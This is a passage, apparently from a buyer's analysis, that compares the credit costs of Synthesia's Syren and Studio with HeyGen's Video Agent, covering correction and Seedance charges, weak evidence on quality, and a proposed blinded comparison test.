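A minute of Studio video uses about 100 credits, or $1.50, so Syren costs 10 to 20 times as much. The warehouse's two-minute briefing would cost $30 to $59 in Syren. In Studio it would cost nothing extra, because every plan includes ten free minutes of Studio video or dubbing a month. However, the Studio user has to do more of the work.

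Synthesia advertises "up to ~7" Syren videos a month on Pro. With 6,000 credits a month, that is about 857 per video, less than the typical range for even a one-minute video. The free credits raise this only to 929. The temporary Syren credits don't explain the gap either, since Synthesia's annual figure of 84 videos from 72,000 credits also comes to 857 per video.

At the typical rate, 857 credits buy between 26 and 51 seconds of video. A Pro customer who wants one-minute videos can expect three to six a month before any corrections.

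Some of Synthesia's "up to" figures are also out of date. In late November it still advertised about 205 survey responses a year on Pro, which matches the 350 credits per response it charged on 3 November. The price had since fallen to 100 credits, which would allow 720 responses a year.

### What corrections add

Syren uses credits while it builds a video and again for every round of chat edits, according to Diaz-Gomes in *How does Synthesia credit consumption work for video edits?*. Synthesia's price list says credits are never used for editing, but this is true only of Studio.

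In Studio, users pay only for new footage, and only when they generate the video again. Replacing three seconds costs about five credits, or seven cents. Deleting words, changing their order or moving the avatar closer to the camera is free. Switching the voice from American to British English costs credits because Studio has to make new footage for everything that voice says.

Diaz-Gomes does not give an amount for a round of Syren edits but refers readers to another help article, *How do Syren credits work?* Synthesia's *Account & Billing* describes that article as covering the credits used per video.

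The amount matters a lot. Suppose the first draft of the warehouse briefing uses 3,000 credits and the user then asks for three rounds of changes. The shares in the table are assumptions.

| Cost of each round, as a share of the first draft | Total credits | Total cost on Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,450 | $51 |
| 20% | 4,800 | $71 |
| 100% | 12,000 | $178 |

In the last case, one two-minute video would use nearly two months of Pro credits. Customers can find out how many credits they are charged by comparing the balance in their billing settings before and after a small edit. Deleting a bad video does not refund the credits.

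### What Seedance footage adds

Diaz-Gomes lists a price for each second of video from Seedance 2.5:

| Resolution | Credits per second | Credits per minute | Cost per minute on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | 13 | 780 | $12 |
| 720p | 30 | 1,800 | $27 |
| 1080p | 70 | 4,200 | $62 |

It is unclear whether these rates apply to Syren's cinematic mode, because they come from a general list of credit prices that does not mention Syren. If they do, a minute at 1080p would use more than twice as many credits as the top of Syren's typical range, while a minute at 720p would fall within it.

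The range may not cover cinematic videos. Synthesia was already using it on 3 November, a week before it released cinematic mode, and had not changed it three weeks later.

At the listed rate, ten seconds of liquid spreading across the warehouse floor would use 700 credits at 1080p, or about $10. A Starter customer's monthly balance would buy 25 seconds of this footage. Anyone planning to use cinematic mode can make one short scene first to see how many credits it uses.

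### Compared with HeyGen

HeyGen's Video Agent also makes a finished video from a prompt. HeyGen's mid-November price list, *The leading AI video generator*, shows a Pro plan with 1,000 credits for $49 a month, but doesn't include the number of credits Video Agent uses per minute.

Luma's *HeyGen Pricing* (September 2026) gives the most recent figure, 40 credits a minute, or 120 with Seedance. Luma competes with HeyGen and has a reason to make it look expensive. Avi's *HeyGen Credit-Based Pricing Plans Explained* puts HeyGen's own rate in June at 20 credits a minute. But Luma mentions rate increases for Video Agent, so 40 is probably right. *HeyGen pricing*, by Anam, another vendor, supports this with a price of about $2 a minute for developers who use Video Agent from their own software.

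| | Syren on Synthesia Pro | Video Agent on HeyGen Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly list price | $89 | $49 |
| Credits for one minute | 1,000 to 2,000 | 40 |
| Cost of one minute | $15 to $30 | $2 |
| Cost of two minutes | $30 to $59 | $4 |
| One minute with Seedance | Unclear | $6 |
| Longest video | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Unused monthly credits | Expire | Last one more month |

For a video of the same length, Syren costs about 8 to 15 times as much as Video Agent. If HeyGen has doubled its rate again since September, Syren would still cost roughly 4 to 8 times as much.

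The price gap is similar for customers who want a stored brand kit. HeyGen included one in its $29 Creator plan in June, and a minute of Video Agent also costs about $2 on that plan. Synthesia's cheapest plan with Brand Kits is Team, where a minute of Syren costs $17 to $33, assuming Syren accepts the kit on that plan.

HeyGen may also charge less for corrections. Avi's *Video Agent* reported in 2025 that HeyGen gave users five free rounds of prompt edits as long as the video did not get longer. HeyGen has changed its plans since, so this may no longer apply.

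At 1,500 credits, a minute of Syren costs about $20 more than a minute of Video Agent, but it could be cheaper overall if employees spend less time correcting it. If an employee's time costs $40 an hour, Syren would have to save half an hour of work per finished minute to make up the difference. That is possible, but only a comparison of the two products could show whether Syren saves that much time.

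### Evidence of quality

No independent test of Syren seems to have appeared between its release and early December 2026. Benchmarks of code-written video come closest to what Syren does, but they tested other systems.

The closest test of Synthesia itself is Comms With AI's *AI avatar video for comms teams*, which the site's founder, Michael MacLennan, ran between 13 and 20 November. He put a 126-word script for a 50-second promotional video through Synthesia, HeyGen and Google Vids, with two rounds in each, and gave all three the same four on-screen cards, logo and disclosure line. He then had HeyGen's newest model, Avatar 6, make a clone from one photo and a 22-second recording.

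MacLennan lists a stock avatar on Synthesia's free plan and does not mention Syren, so the trial is best read as a test of Synthesia's avatars. Because the trial started from a finished script, it also could not have shown how well Syren turns a document into one.

Someone close to MacLennan watched his HeyGen clone, advised him to look at the camera more, and was astonished to learn that it wasn't him. MacLennan also thought the clone read the script closer to the way he meant it than he did himself. He advises organisations not to use AI presenters under their own name because they are now so convincing.

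This anecdote is weak evidence. MacLennan reports the result as "1 of 1", and one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

Vendors' claims are more impressive and harder to interpret. HeyGen says Avatar 6 is "84.4% indistinguishable from real footage" and ranks first on a leaderboard called Avatar Arena. Comms With AI quotes HeyGen's launch slogan, that 84% of people could not tell the avatar from the real person. The meaning of that figure depends on what viewers were asked. If they saw one clip and had to say whether it was real, the figure should be compared with how often they believed genuine footage. If they had to pick the real clip from a pair, half would have been wrong by guessing. Neither test would show whether a whole video is accurate or on-brand.

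Synthesia calls itself the "#1 rated AI Video Platform" and elsewhere cites more than 2,000 five-star reviews on G2. These reviews, like its average G2 score, are for the whole platform. Synthesia's price list also quotes customers at Teleperformance, Nestlé and WBS Training, who praise its speed and how it helps with localised training and explaining new processes. Synthesia chose these quotes, and none mentions Syren.

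### A fair test

A useful test would compare Syren with HeyGen's Video Agent, Synthesia's Assistant and a human video editor. Each would get the same 20 briefs, on subjects such as a safety procedure, a set of sales figures or a change in holiday policy. The source documents, target length and brand rules would also be the same, including numbers for motion and pacing. The testers should finish within a week or two, because Syren changed a lot in its first weeks.

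Before anyone makes the videos, two people would list the facts each video must contain. They would then count the missing, wrong or invented facts in the pictures and narration, and mark the errors that could cause harm. Even if none of Syren's 20 videos contained a harmful error, the true share of videos with one could still be as high as 14%, so a company that makes safety videos would need a larger sample.

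Raters would then watch two videos made from the same brief, in random order, without knowing who or what made them. The testers would have to pay for plans without watermarks and export every video at the same resolution. Some raters may still recognise a well-known Synthesia avatar, which the testers could check by asking them at the end to guess which tool made each video.

The result should count briefs rather than individual votes, because ten people who watch the same pair are all judging the same two videos. If the two tools were equally good, one of them would win at least 15 of the 20 briefs about 4% of the time, and at least 14 about 12% of the time, so a result of 14 to 6 would be much less convincing than 15 to 5.

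The number of revisions is harder to measure fairly, because a patient user can always ask for one more change. A reviewer who doesn't know which tool made the video could list its faults, and an operator could pass the list to the tool word for word. They would repeat this until the reviewer accepts the video or five rounds have passed. The testers would record the number of rounds, the credits used and the minutes of human work. They should separately report any videos the reviewer never accepted, since leaving them out would make a tool that fails completely on difficult briefs look better than it is.

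Such a test is affordable. At the Pro rate, 20 one-minute first drafts would cost about $445 with Syren, which uses 1,500 credits for each, and about $39 with Video Agent. Making each video twice to see how much the results vary would double both figures. Corrections would cost extra, and the test would also show how much Syren charges for them.
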